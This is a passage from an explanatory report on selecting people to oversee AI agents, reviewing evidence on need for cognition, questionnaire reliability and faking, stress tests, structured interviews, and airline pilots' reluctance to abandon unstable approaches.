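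Pitts and colleagues found that none of the traits and skills they measured beforehand predicted participants' acceptance of wrong advice. They suggest that overreliance develops during the interaction rather than from existing traits. Another explanation is that the study was too small. With 50 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real correlation of 0.20.

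### Enjoying hard thinking

Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, and to prefer complex problems to simple ones. It differs from intelligence, since an intelligent person may prefer not to think hard when a machine offers an answer. The trait is attractive in overseers because they must keep checking a system that is usually right.

In the Python study, need for cognition correlated 0.37 with appropriate reliance, the share of suggestions that students handled correctly by following good ones and rejecting bad ones. This was about as high as the correlation for programming knowledge. But most of the benefit seems to have come from the good suggestions. Students high in need for cognition rejected fewer of them (−0.31), but the trait had no significant relation to accepting bad ones. For an overseer, this would mean fewer false overrides but not necessarily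 fewer misses. The questions were also specifically about enjoying programming problems, so the score may partly reflect interest and skill in programming.

Jones and colleagues found a different pattern when students discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant. A student one standard deviation above average in need for cognition was 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. The effect was small, given that the assistants often persuaded around half of the participants, and it just missed statistical significance after a correction for the ten traits tested. The analysis combined true and false advice, so people who enjoy thinking may have been better at spotting false arguments or just harder to persuade of anything.

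Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly on their own, but they were not harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues suggest that willingness to think carefully about an argument may protect people better than expertise does. However, self-rated expertise is a poor substitute for a knowledge test, and only 3 per cent of the ratings were "advanced".

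Two other studies are less encouraging. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), need for cognition did not predict whether people chose to use AI on a task, but a favourable attitude to AI did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measured a related trait, actively open-minded thinking, which is the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view. When participants judged AI responses, some of which contained errors, those with higher scores were less accurate (an odds ratio of 0.72). Perhaps they were too willing to trust the AI, or to doubt responses that were correct. An employer shouldn't assume that people with traits that sound like good thinking will be better at overriding AI.

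### How short scales hide a relation

Some of these correlations may be low because the questionnaires were poor. Brady and colleagues found that automation researchers often used very short personality scales, such as the Ten Item Personality Inventory, which has two statements per trait. Many did not report how reliable their scales were. Brady and colleagues conclude that unreliable scales almost certainly reduced the correlations.

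The size of the reduction follows from a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

Suppose conscientiousness and catching faults have a true correlation of 0.30. If a questionnaire with only two statements on conscientiousness has a reliability of 0.5, and the measure of catching faults has a reliability of 0.7, the expected correlation in a study is 0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.18. This is lower than the true correlation partly because the questionnaire is unreliable, but a reader might conclude that conscientiousness hardly matters. With a questionnaire whose reliability is 0.9, the expected correlation would be about 0.24.

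Longer scales are more reliable because random errors in the answers tend to cancel out. If *k* statements correlate *r* with one another on average, the reliability of their total is:

reliability = *kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

For a broad trait, the average correlation between statements, *r*, might be about 0.25. Two statements would then give a reliability of 0.40, ten would give 0.77 and twenty would give 0.87. Going from two to ten statements adds perhaps a minute per trait, which is little time in a hiring process.

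Short scales can be reliable by this measure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* used three statements on need for cognition, and their internal consistency (how closely the answers agree) was 0.88 among 455 people. By the formula above, the statements must have correlated with one another at about 0.7. This can happen when the statements are nearly the same. Such a scale measures a narrow preference consistently, but it may leave out much of a broad trait. Internal consistency also doesn't show whether people would give the same answers a month later.

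Researchers can reverse the first formula to estimate the true correlation, dividing 0.18 by 0.59 to get 0.30. This estimate helps them decide whether a trait is worth studying. An employer, however, will hire people using the actual questionnaire, errors included, so the employer can fairly correct for errors in the measure of performance, which gives 0.21, but not for errors in the questionnaire. The correction also magnifies uncertainty. In a study of 50 people, an observed correlation of 0.18 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.11 to 0.43. After correction for both reliabilities, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.73, which is too wide to support any decision.

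### Applicants who give the right answers

Job applicants have a reason to exaggerate on personality questionnaires, just as they do when rating their own concentration. They can easily guess that an overseer shouldn't agree with "My mind often wanders". The desired answers on scales for resilience, coping and need for cognition are just as easy to guess.

Exaggerated answers harm selection only when some applicants exaggerate more than others, because equal exaggeration would leave the ranking unchanged. The harm is greatest when the employer hires only the top scorers. Suppose one applicant in five raises their score by one standard deviation, the rest answer honestly, and both groups are equally conscientious. If the employer hires the top-scoring tenth, about 55 per cent of those hired will be exaggerators. This is especially bad when hiring overseers, who need to report honestly when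 they have missed something.

Some psychologists reply that a degree of exaggeration is harmless, because people who know how a good overseer should behave may also behave that way at work. This may be true of how they deal with colleagues, where people can keep up a good impression. It is less convincing for vigilance, because people who know they should stay alert at four in the morning can still fall asleep.

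A more practical way to stop candidates from claiming every virtue is to use a forced-choice questionnaire. The candidate sees two or more statements that sound equally good, such as "I check my work twice" and "I stay calm when others are upset", and chooses the one that describes them best. The US armed forces use a test of this kind, the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System.

With simple scoring of forced-choice questions, every point for carefulness is a point lost for calmness, so all candidates end up with the same total. The scores show whether a person is more careful than calm, but not whether they are more careful than the next candidate, which an employer needs to know. Newer statistical models can estimate each person's level on each trait from the pattern of choices, but they need many well-matched statements and a large group of people to calibrate them.

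Forced-choice questions make exaggeration harder but do not prevent it. A candidate who has read the job advertisement may guess that the employer values calmness over friendliness and choose accordingly. The employer can make this less likely by matching statements on how desirable they seem for the particular job, as well as in general. Nobody seems to have tested whether forced-choice scores predict correct halts by people overseeing AI systems.

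## Tests of reaction to stress

Candidates can claim on a questionnaire that they stay calm in an emergency, so some employers prefer to put them under stress and watch. The name "stress test" is used for three different measurements: how strongly someone's body reacts to a standard stressor, how well they perform when a task gets faster or harder, and how they say they cope. These can disagree, since a candidate may decide well while their heart races, or feel fine and miss the alarm. Laboratory experiments show that stress slightly impairs memory on average, but there is much less evidence that a person's own reaction in a test predicts their decisions at work. Of the three measurements, the case is strongest for testing performance as a task gets faster or harder.

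### A speech, a row of lights and a questionnaire

The best-known way to measure bodily reaction to stress is the Trier Social Stress Test. Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch (2015), in *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm*, describe it as a mock job interview that makes people feel judged. In the version used in *Cortisol reactivity to psychosocial stress is greater in sexual risk takers*, participants have five minutes to prepare a speech and five minutes to convince three strangers that they are the best candidate for their dream job. They then spend five minutes repeatedly subtracting 17 from 2,038, starting over after any mistake. The panel ignores questions about how they are doing, and participants are told that a camera is recording them.

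Researchers track heart rate during the test and often take saliva samples to measure cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. They usually score the rise from the resting level. According to Pabst, Brand and Wolf (2013), cortisol peaks about 20 to 40 minutes after the stress begins. An overseer with thirty seconds to halt an agent must therefore act long before the peak. Heart rate changes much faster, but it also rises when people are eager.

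Cortisol is also a poor guide to how stressed people feel. The review *Coping with Stress in Athletes* cites an analysis in which only about a quarter of studies using the Trier test found a significant correlation between cortisol and perceived emotional stress.

The Determination Test, sold by Schuhfried, measures performance at speed. Coloured lights and tones come one after another, and the candidate answers each with the matching button or foot pedal. In the adaptive version, the signals come faster when the candidate keeps up and slower when they fall behind, so everyone ends up working near their limit. The score counts correct, wrong and missed responses. Since every signal requires a response under a fixed rule, the test can't show whether a person would leave a working system alone.

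Results on older devices of this kind can depend greatly on the version of the test. In *The Impact of Time Pressure on the Results of Psychotechnical Tests*, Korban and Taraszkiewicz-Łyda (2022) gave 78 Polish engineering students two reaction tests at fixed speeds. At 50 signals a minute, about 68 per cent of the students scored in the high range (the paper prints 69.7, apparently with two digits swapped). On another device, at 107 signals a minute, none did, and 63 per cent scored in the low range.

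The two sets of scores still correlated 0.54, which puzzled the researchers, but a correlation compares people's rankings, and students can keep roughly the same order while all of them do worse. An employer who rejects everyone in the "low" range would reject most of these students on one device and few on the other. The devices differed in more than speed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in scores was due to speed.

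The third kind of test is a self-report scale. People taking the Brief Resilience Scale, for example, rate how far they agree with six statements about recovering from hard times. The scale takes a minute and needs no equipment, but applicants can fake it as easily as other questionnaires. Self-reported stress tolerance also predicted multitasking poorly in the Air Force meta-analysis.

### What stress does on average

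*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants. Executive functions are the abilities people use to control their thinking and behaviour. Each study compared people who had been through a stressor, such as the Trier test, with people who had not. In the table, *g* is the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations, and a negative value means stress made performance worse.

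| Ability | Studies | Average effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 34 | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility (switching between rules or tasks) | 6 | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Cognitive inhibition (ignoring distractions) | 16 | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Response inhibition (holding back an action) | 6 | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |

These effects are small. With a *g* of −0.20, a randomly chosen stressed person would still outscore a randomly chosen unstressed one about 44 times in 100. The effect on working memory was −0.30 when people had to hold a lot in mind, but −0.05, and possibly zero, when they did not. More severe stressors also did more harm. An overseer monitoring one simple process may lose little under stress, while one who has to remember what an agent did over the last fifty steps may lose more. Shields and colleagues left out experiments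 in which people did two tasks at once, so the averages don't cover an overseer who watches several agents.

The apparent improvement in response inhibition is doubtful. Dang (2017), in a commentary also called *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, objected to how Shields and colleagues had classified four studies. These studies used a task in which people respond to most signals but hold back when a rare one appears. Shields and colleagues had counted it as a test of ignoring distractions. Dang counted it as a test of response inhibition instead, which reduced the average effect on response inhibition from 0.30 to 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the original classification as based on previous research. Whoever is right, an employer shouldn't rely on a benefit that depends on how four studies are classified.

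Later experiments support the result for working memory better than the other results. Guo's *Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function* reports that a group version of the Trier test impaired working memory but did not affect response inhibition, the ability to ignore distractions, or flexibility. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reports that stress briefly improved switching between tasks, the opposite of the average in the table.

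The effect of stress on decisions is less clear. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* summarises a meta-analysis by Starcke and Brand, which found that stress significantly affected decisions only when seeking rewards and taking risks was a bad strategy. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) pooled 11 studies of whether stress makes people prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*. The average effect was −0.18, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.20, so they found no consistent effect but could not rule out a moderate one.

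A change in an overseer's willingness to take risks under stress could matter a lot. Letting an AI agent run when it is behaving suspiciously is a gamble, while halting it causes a small but certain loss, so an overseer who becomes bolder under stress might need more evidence before halting it. Researchers disagree about whether stress makes people take more risks or fewer. *Stress and risk* (Parslow and Rose, 2022) lists 16 earlier experiments. Five found more risk-taking (at least in some participants or conditions), three found more caution, three found both, and five found no significant effect.

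Parslow and Rose suspected that some of these results came from mistakes. In their experiment, people chose repeatedly between two coin-toss lotteries, one of which got steadily better. A consistent person switches to the improving lottery once and stays with it. Someone who switches back has made an error, but a researcher who only counts safe choices will record it as caution. If stress makes people more careless, it can appear to have changed their attitude to risk.

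The experiment put some of the 194 participants through a group version of the Trier test and found no overall change in attitudes to risk. People with lower cognitive ability made more inconsistent choices, but stress did not significantly widen the gap. If that holds for overseers, an ordinary ability test would identify the people whose decisions are erratic, and putting them under stress first would add little. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect a medium-sized effect on risk-taking but could have missed a small one.

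The effect of stress on risk-taking may also depend on when it is measured. In an experiment with 40 people, Pabst and colleagues found that participants were more cautious 5 and 18 minutes after the stress began, and took more risks at 28 minutes, when cortisol peaked. Parslow and Rose tested their participants 35 minutes after the start. These results don't show what people do in the first few seconds of an emergency.

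### Stress and time pressure

An overseer's deadline can cause mistakes without causing stress. Someone who has five seconds to read a log entry will miss things they would notice in twenty, even if they are calm, because they have seen less of the evidence. People become stressed when they feel that the demands on them exceed what they can cope with. The Trier test causes stress but doesn't involve an emergency decision, and a timed word game may cause little stress.

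The meta-analysis of executive functions by Shields and colleagues included an experiment only if its stressor was established, put people under social evaluation, or produced a biological stress response. An experiment that only hurried people would not have qualified, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about the effects of deadlines.

Reaction speed and reaction to stress are hard to test separately, because a fast enough pace is itself stressful. In *Effects of Acute Laboratory Stress on Executive Functions*, Starcke, Wiesen and colleagues (2016) used a computerised addition task with a set pace as the stressor. The 20 people who did it had higher heart rates and reported more stress than 20 who rested. A low score on the Determination Test could therefore mean that the candidate reacts slowly, panicked, or both.

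An employer who wants to know whether the deadline or the audience is affecting a candidate has to change one thing at a time. Suppose a candidate judges 90 per cent of an agent's actions correctly with twenty seconds for each, 75 per cent with five seconds, and 65 per cent with five seconds and a panel of strangers watching. The shorter deadline lowered the score by 15 percentage points, and the audience lowered it by another 10. A slower system or a better display would help with the deadline, while practice in front of others might help with the audience.

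### Does the reaction predict decisions at work?

The average effect of stress doesn't show whether stress tests are useful for selection. If stress lowers everyone's working memory by a fifth of a standard deviation, the best candidates at rest are still the best under stress, and a stress test adds nothing. If most people are unaffected and a few do much worse, the average could be the same, but an employer would want to identify those few. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to measure the same people's reactions more than once and then see how they perform in the job.

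Comparisons between studies weaken the main reason for measuring cortisol in candidates, which is to see how much stress is impairing their thinking. Studies in which the stressor raised cortisol more did not find significantly larger effects on working memory or inhibition. When Shields and colleagues compared stress with experiments that gave people cortisol directly, stress impaired executive functions overall, but cortisol did not. Individuals with strong cortisol reactions could still perform worse, because these results compare studies rather than individuals.

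Self-reported stress predicted performance somewhat better in a small experiment. In *Learning aptitude, spatial orientation and cognitive flexibility tested in a virtual labyrinth*, Delahaye, Lemoine and colleagues (2015) had 31 volunteers give a speech to a virtual audience of 80 and then find their way out of a virtual labyrinth while water rose around them. The more stressful the volunteers had found the speech, the worse they learned the route and kept their bearings. They rated their stress before entering the labyrinth, so their ratings weren't excuses for a bad result. However, the researchers tested several ratings against several kinds of error and used tests that look for a relation in only one direction, which makes chance findings more likely. They also measured performance only on another laboratory task the same day.

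Lebedeva and Balakaeva (2021), in *Cognitive performance under stress*, compared 50 male fire cadets with 50 male civilian students in Russia. Some people in each group saw and heard recordings of emergencies, and everyone took the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong.

| Group | Time without recordings | Time with recordings | Correct without | Correct with |
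|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire cadets | 166 s | 122 s | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| Students | 113 s | 123 s | 1.06 | 1.32 |

Lebedeva and Balakaeva conclude that stress improved the cadets' speed. The cadets who had seen the emergencies were significantly faster, but they also got slightly fewer puzzles right. Although the difference in accuracy was not significant, it is what we would expect if they had thought less before answering, which is a weakness in a test designed to catch hasty answers. The difference in speed was the only significant result among about eight comparisons.

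The comparison by experience contains an error. The abstract gives an average time of 159.7 seconds both for the 30 cadets who had worked in emergencies and for the 20 who had not, but an average of 143.5 seconds for all 50. The two groups can't both be above the overall average. Even without this error, the experiment compared groups and did not follow the cadets to real fires, so it can't show whether an individual's reaction predicts how well he will make decisions there.

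*Associations Among Emotional Intelligence, Job Stress, and Clinical Decision‐Making*, by Emami, Sadafi and colleagues (2026), reports a questionnaire survey of 250 prehospital emergency staff in Kurdistan Province, Iran. Emotional intelligence, here meaning how well people believe they recognise and manage emotions, correlated 0.12 with clinical decision-making, and job stress correlated −0.05. Neither correlation was significant, and neither measure consistently predicted decision-making in the researchers' models.

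This finding supports only limited conclusions. Staff rated their own decision-making in another questionnaire, so nobody checked whether they had treated a patient correctly. The job stress questionnaire asks about workload, support from managers and similar conditions, so an employer can't use it on applicants who haven't started the job. It measures how stressful people find their work rather than how they react to a sudden emergency.

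The statistics are also inconsistent. Emotional intelligence correlates positively with decision-making, but its coefficient is negative in the model that includes only it and job stress. The reported correlations imply a positive coefficient. For the model that adds age, experience and other background facts, the paper reports a *p*-value of 0.104, but the accompanying test statistic implies a value below 0.01. The study therefore gives employers no reason to use either questionnaire, but it is only weak evidence that reactions to stress don't matter.

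*Experimental study and clustering of operating staff of search systems* (Shakhovska, Kaminskyi and Khudoba, 2023) proposes a way to select people who search images on a screen, and its test comes closer to an overseer's shift. The researchers first show a group 180 images for 30 seconds each and time how long people take to find an object. They then build a new sequence mostly from images that people solved in under two seconds, with an occasional one that took more than 18. The candidate settles into an easy rhythm until a hard image appears, with only about 20 seconds to solve it. The researchers call this a "micro-stress" and group candidates by how they respond.

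The long easy stretch followed by sudden difficulty imitates oversight well. But a candidate might be slow on the hard images because they are bad at finding hidden objects, not because they are stressed. The employer could check by also giving them a sequence of only hard images and seeing whether they are slower when the hard images come as a surprise. Shakhovska and colleagues sorted the candidates into groups but did not test whether the groups later differed at work.

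The combination of pilot tests that Schuhfried cites included stress tolerance, but the combined figure doesn't show how much that part contributed.

### Why the drop in a score is hard to measure

The obvious way to measure someone's reaction to stress is to test them at rest and under stress, then subtract one score from the other. Unfortunately, this change score can be unreliable even when both tests are good. If the two tests have the same reliability and the same spread of scores:

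reliability of the change = (reliability of each test − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

If both scores have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate at 0.70, the reliability of the change between them is (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or 0.33.

To see why, suppose that each test has a standard deviation of 10 points, or a variance of 100. Of this, 80 reflects real differences between people and 20 is random error. People who do well at rest mostly do well under stress too, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the real differences and leaves only 20 units of real variance. The errors on the two days are independent, so their variances add up to 40. Real differences in reaction therefore make up only 20 of the 60 units of variance in the change score, or a third.

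Two candidates who react identically to stress would typically differ by about 9 points on such a measure by chance. If the real reaction to stress correlated 0.30 with later performance, and the employer measured performance perfectly, the measured change would correlate about 0.17 with performance. If the employer judged performance from a single emergency, with the reliability of 0.36 estimated from the Leeds driving experiment, the correlation would be about 0.10.

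Good luck in the resting test also distorts a change score. Someone who guesses well in that test will probably score lower in the next one, and the employer will attribute the drop to stress. This is one reason for caution about the 48-hour military study, which sorted men by how much their scores had changed.

Change scores are not always this unreliable. If people differed so much in their reactions to stress that the two scores correlated only 0.40, the reliability of the change would be 0.67. Longer tests also help, but an employer would have to more than double the length of both to raise their reliability from 0.80 to 0.90, and the reliability of the change would then rise only from 0.33 to about 0.53.

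The cortisol rise is also a change score, so its reliability depends partly on the correlation between resting and peak cortisol. None of the studies in the Shields meta-analysis reported that correlation, so the team assumed a value of 0.3. If that is right and each measurement has a reliability of 0.80, the rise would have a respectable reliability of 0.71. But Shields and colleagues note that illness, medication, hormonal contraceptives, smoking and a high body mass index all affect biological reactions to stress, so an employer who ranked applicants by cortisol would partly be ranking them by these factors.

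### Getting used to the test

People also react less strongly when a stressor is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. *Neuroendocrine Response and State Anxiety Due to Psychosocial Stress Decrease* limited how often its participants took the Trier test because repeating it may cause learning and habituation. A candidate who has already taken the test for another employer may therefore look calmer than an equally nervous newcomer. An employer who retests a borderline candidate has the same problem, because the second result doesn't measure quite the same thing as the first.

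Habituation also happens at work. An overseer who deals with an alarm every week may soon stop finding alarms frightening. If so, their first reaction to a panel of strangers is a poor guide to how they will react to their tenth alarm. The first reaction may matter more for someone who faces one alarm in five years.

Perhaps employers should measure how fast people get used to stress. *Influence of resilience on autonomic nervous system habituation to repeated stress exposure* takes this approach, using repeated Trier tests, heart-rate measurements and the Brief Resilience Scale. This measure may be too unreliable for selection, though, because habituation is the difference between two reactions, each of which is itself a change from baseline. If each reaction had a reliability of 0.33 and the two reactions correlated at 0.20, the difference between them would have a reliability of only about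 0.16.

The preparation is also demanding. In that study, participants had to avoid alcohol and hard exercise for 24 hours and food and drink for one hour, then sit for 45 minutes before the test began. Each session took about two hours. Job applicants' results are harder to interpret, because the Trier test imitates a job interview and they are at a real one. Their heart rates may be high when the employer takes the "resting" measurement, so a very nervous candidate could show a small rise and appear calm.

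### Testing performance under load

People who favour stress tests can reply that most of these problems come from measuring the reaction. An employer needs to know how well a candidate performs when the work is difficult and time is short, and the score under load measures that directly. The employer doesn't need to know how far the score drops or how fast the candidate's heart beats. In the example above, the score under load has a reliability of 0.80, compared with 0.33 for the drop. Using it also avoids favouring weak candidates just because their scores stay the same.

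This is a good argument, but a test under load may duplicate a test the employer already uses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a calm monitoring test correlates 0.30 with later performance, the same test under load correlates 0.35, and the two correlate 0.70 with each other. Using both would raise the correlation only from 0.35 to about 0.36. In that case, the employer would do better to replace the calm test than to add a second one. The test under load might not predict better, so the employer would have to check it against planted faults.

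The demands of the test should resemble those of the job. The working-memory results suggest that an easy task will hardly distinguish between candidates under stress, so the test should give them enough to keep track of. The extra pressure could come from a second agent or a shorter deadline rather than a speech about a dream job. For an overseer who will have thirty seconds to understand a log and decide, a test with thirty-second decisions is more relevant than one with 107 signals a minute, which mostly measures how fast someone can press buttons.

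## Structured interviews and the willingness to stop

Candidates lose nothing by stopping the system in a test, but at work an overseer who halts an agent may delay orders, contradict a manager and later have to justify a stop that turned out to be unnecessary. Someone can therefore recognise a fault and still let the system run. Employers usually try to assess willingness to stop by asking about it, and a structured interview is the most careful way to ask. These interviews predict ordinary job performance fairly well, but evidence from airlines and maintenance crews suggests that general assertiveness matters less than how risky a situation looks and how easy it is to stop.

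### Building the interview

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and forms an impression. In a structured interview, the employer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers by the same rules. Structure is a matter of degree. *Structured interviews*, by Huffcutt and Murphy, cites a review that lists up to 18 structuring elements and found that interviews use about six of them on average.

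The employer first collects critical incidents, which OPM, the US government's personnel office, describes as examples of notably good or bad job performance. For an overseer, good performance might be halting an agent just before it emailed the wrong customers, and bad performance might be halting an agent three times in a day over a harmless warning.

In the method OPM teaches, a second group of experts reads each incident and decides which competency it best illustrates. The employer then turns the incidents that pass this check into questions. In OPM's example, an employee calmly helped a distressed client whose cheque was late. The resulting question describes an angry client with the same complaint and asks how the candidate would handle it.

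Next, the experts write sample answers for different points on the rating scale. An open textbook from eCampusOntario calls this a scoring guide and says that scales usually have three to five points. Without sample answers, one interviewer may give a 4 for confidence while another gives a 4 for caution.

Two or more interviewers score each answer before they compare notes. If one interviewer's ratings have a reliability of 0.60, averaging two interviewers' ratings raises it to 0.75, and averaging three raises it to 0.82. These figures assume that the interviewers make independent errors. If the most senior interviewer starts by saying how much they liked the candidate, the others may repeat that person's errors.

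### Past conduct, imagined situations and written tests

Interviewers can ask what candidates did in the past or what they would do in an imagined situation. According to OPM, both kinds of question are effective, but questions about the past have shown higher validity for highly complex jobs. Asking about the past also makes it harder to give a purely theoretical answer, because the interviewer can ask what happened next.

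Few candidates have overseen an AI system, so a question about the past has to be broader: "Tell me about the last time you thought something at work might be going wrong but weren't sure. What did you do?" The question specifies the *last* time because, as Huffcutt and Murphy point out, many questions let candidates describe either a typical day or their best one, and performance on the two correlates only weakly. An employer who wants to know what an overseer will do on an ordinary night shift should ask for a recent example rather than the candidate's proudest one.

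Questions about the past are also demanding, because candidates have to understand the question, search their memory, compare several events, recall the details of one and turn them into a story, all within seconds. Huffcutt and Murphy suggest breaking the question into small steps, as lawyers do with witnesses. They also warn that lively speakers can outshine more capable candidates. This is a particular problem when hiring overseers, who may spend a whole shift in silence.

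A situational judgement test avoids the problem by presenting imagined situations in writing, usually with several possible responses. One version asks candidates to pick the best response, and the other asks which they would be most likely to choose. An employer can test hundreds of people at once and set a time limit. Hough and Oswald's *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* gives an average validity of 0.26 for both versions, compared with 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

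The disadvantage for selecting overseers is that the test lists the options. A candidate who would never have thought of holding a single payment can still recognise it as the sensible choice, whereas in an interview they have to think of it themselves.

### A question about unclear evidence

The following imagined situation could test how a candidate decides when the evidence is unclear:

> You are watching an AI agent that pays suppliers. It has changed one supplier's bank details and will send that supplier €40,000 in 60 seconds. The log contains a request number for the change, but the request system is down, so you can't check it. You can hold this payment, which would make it a few hours late, or halt the agent, which would delay all of today's payments. Last week your manager complained about unnecessary stops. What do you do?

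To write the scoring guide, the experts have to decide how much suspicion justifies each action. Written as a probability, the signal detection rule for keeping expected losses low is to intervene when:

probability of a fault > cost of a false halt ÷ (cost of a false halt + cost of a miss)

Suppose a wrong payment would lose the full €40,000, holding a correct payment costs €200 in extra work, and halting a sound agent costs €5,000. The overseer should then hold the payment if the chance of a fault is above about 0.5 per cent, but halt the agent only above about 11 per cent. Most changes of bank details are genuine, so the payment is probably fine, but the best answer is still to hold it.

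| Score | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| 1 (poor) | "I'd let it go through. There's a request number, and I can't prove anything is wrong." Or: "I'd ring my manager and wait for an answer." |
| 3 (adequate) | "I'd halt the agent to be safe." The candidate acts in time but doesn't consider the cheaper option or say what to check next. |
| 5 (good) | "I'd hold the payment, because we may not get the money back and a delay does little harm. Then I'd ring the supplier on the number in our old records and check whether the agent has changed anyone else's details. If it has, I'd halt it. I'd also write down why I did it." |

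Interviewers can give a 2 or a 4 to answers that fall in between. They should also ask every candidate the same follow-up question, such as "What if your manager told you to release the payment before you had reached the supplier?"

As in any test of overseers, the right answer should sometimes be to leave the system running. For example, an agent scheduling hospital deliveries might show a familiar warning when its next step is easy to undo and halting the agent would delay medicines.

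Even good interview questions don't reproduce the time pressure of the job. The candidate has several minutes to discuss a decision that an overseer must make in one minute, so the answer shows what they think is right but not whether they would do it in time.

### What interviews predict

SIOP, the American professional body for work psychologists, reports that structured interviews had the highest average validity, 0.42, in a 2022 reanalysis of selection research. But Huffcutt and Murphy note that the validity varies by about 0.24 in either direction, or from about 0.18 to 0.66. An employer choosing between two random candidates would pick the better performer about 56 times in 100 at the low end of that range and about 73 times at the high end.

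Researchers have mostly compared interview ratings with supervisors' ratings of ordinary work. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), a meta-analysis of 245 validity coefficients from 86,311 people, distinguished three criteria: job performance, training performance and how long people stayed in the job. None of these measures whether a person stopped something dangerous in time.

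One can also object to quoting any single validity figure for interviews, because an interview is a method that an employer can use to measure bookkeeping knowledge, friendliness or willingness to stop a machine. Hough and Oswald argue that validity depends largely on whether the predictor and the criterion reflect the same qualities. On this view, structured interviews do well partly because employers base them on an analysis of the job, so the questions cover things that matter in it.

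Hough and Oswald support this with research on medical students. Situational judgement tests about dealing with people predicted performance at medical schools that emphasised patient care, but not at those that emphasised basic science. They also mention a meta-analysis of narrow mental abilities that fits less well, in which matching the ability to the tasks of the job made little difference to validity. They suggest that the performance measures were too broad to detect the effect of matching. That may be right, but the argument is hard to test if poor performance measures can explain every failure.

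The objection is especially important for overseers, because supervisors may mark them down for stopping the work. Hough and Oswald also note that likeable people may get higher ratings from both interviewers and supervisors, which raises the correlation without showing that the interview predicts good work. An interview could therefore have a validity of 0.42 against supervisor ratings and still favour people who are reluctant to stop anything.

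### Why pilots continue unstable approaches

Airline pilots regularly face a decision much like the overseer's. An aircraft coming in to land must have the right path, speed, rate of descent and settings by a certain height, often 1,000 or 500 feet. If it doesn't, the approach is unstable, and most airlines require a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again.

Pilots rarely comply with the rule to go around (abandon the landing) when an approach is unstable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95 to 97 per cent of these to landing. In 10,000 approaches, that means 350 to 400 unstable ones and only about 10 to 20 go-arounds. The figures come from sources dating from about 2011, though the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases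 Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) gave similar ones.

To find out why, the Presage Group, a consultancy where Curtis worked, surveyed 2,340 pilots around the world. Each pilot recalled either their most recent go-around or the most recent unstable approach they had continued. About half had experienced both in the past five years, and the researchers randomly chose which one they would describe. The table compares the pilots who described a go-around with those who described a continued approach. The first five ratings are out of 6 and the last two are out of 4.

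| Rating | Recalled a go-around | Recalled continuing | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General willingness to challenge crew members | 4.92 | 4.96 | No |
| Confidence in performing a go-around | 5.29 | 5.34 | No |
| Expected company support for a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 | No |
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 | Yes |
| Able to anticipate a go-around | 4.11 | 3.29 | Yes |
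| Influence of peer or professional pressure to land | 1.55 | 1.81 | Yes |
| Influence of commercial pressure to land | 1.43 | 1.60 | Yes |

Nearly all the pilots claimed to be willing to challenge colleagues, whichever event they described. The two groups differed most in how dangerous the approach had seemed. Both groups rated commercial and peer pressure as a weak influence.

Blajev and Curtis also report that pilots who continued felt less comfortable challenging others and more inhibited by the cockpit's hierarchy. Someone had urged a go-around in 56 per cent of the recalled go-arounds but in only 13 per cent of the continued approaches. Rank may also play a part. Captains made up 64 per cent of the pilots who had only gone around and 46 per cent of those who had only continued. A person who is generally willing to speak up can therefore still keep quiet beside a particular captain.

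Fear of punishment explains less than one might expect about why pilots landed instead of going around. Only 3 to 7 per cent of pilots in each group said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while 43 to 50 per cent said it reprimanded them for unstable approaches. Most pilots who landed therefore had little reason to expect blame for an unnecessary go-around.

The pilots answered from memory, and a safe landing can make an approach seem less risky in hindsight. Pilots who described a go-around had also more often faced wind shear, poor visibility or a contaminated runway, so they may have judged correctly that the danger was greater. Random assignment makes the two groups of pilots similar but doesn't remove these differences between the events they described.

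Some pilots may also have been right to continue. Crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous result, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. Many pilots consider the official limits unrealistic and think they can still correct their speed or rate of descent at about 500 feet. The compliance rate therefore doesn't measure how often pilots make the right decision. However, pilots who had continued rated the correctness of their decision at only 3.5 out of 6 on average, even though most of the landings they recalled were normal. Those who had gone around gave theirs an average of 5.7.

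The most worrying result for an employer interviewing overseers is that stated willingness was similar. If nearly everyone says they would speak up, an employer can't use that answer to distinguish between candidates. Asking what would make a situation risky enough to stop may be more informative, because the recalled decisions differed most on that point.

### Workers' authority to stop a job

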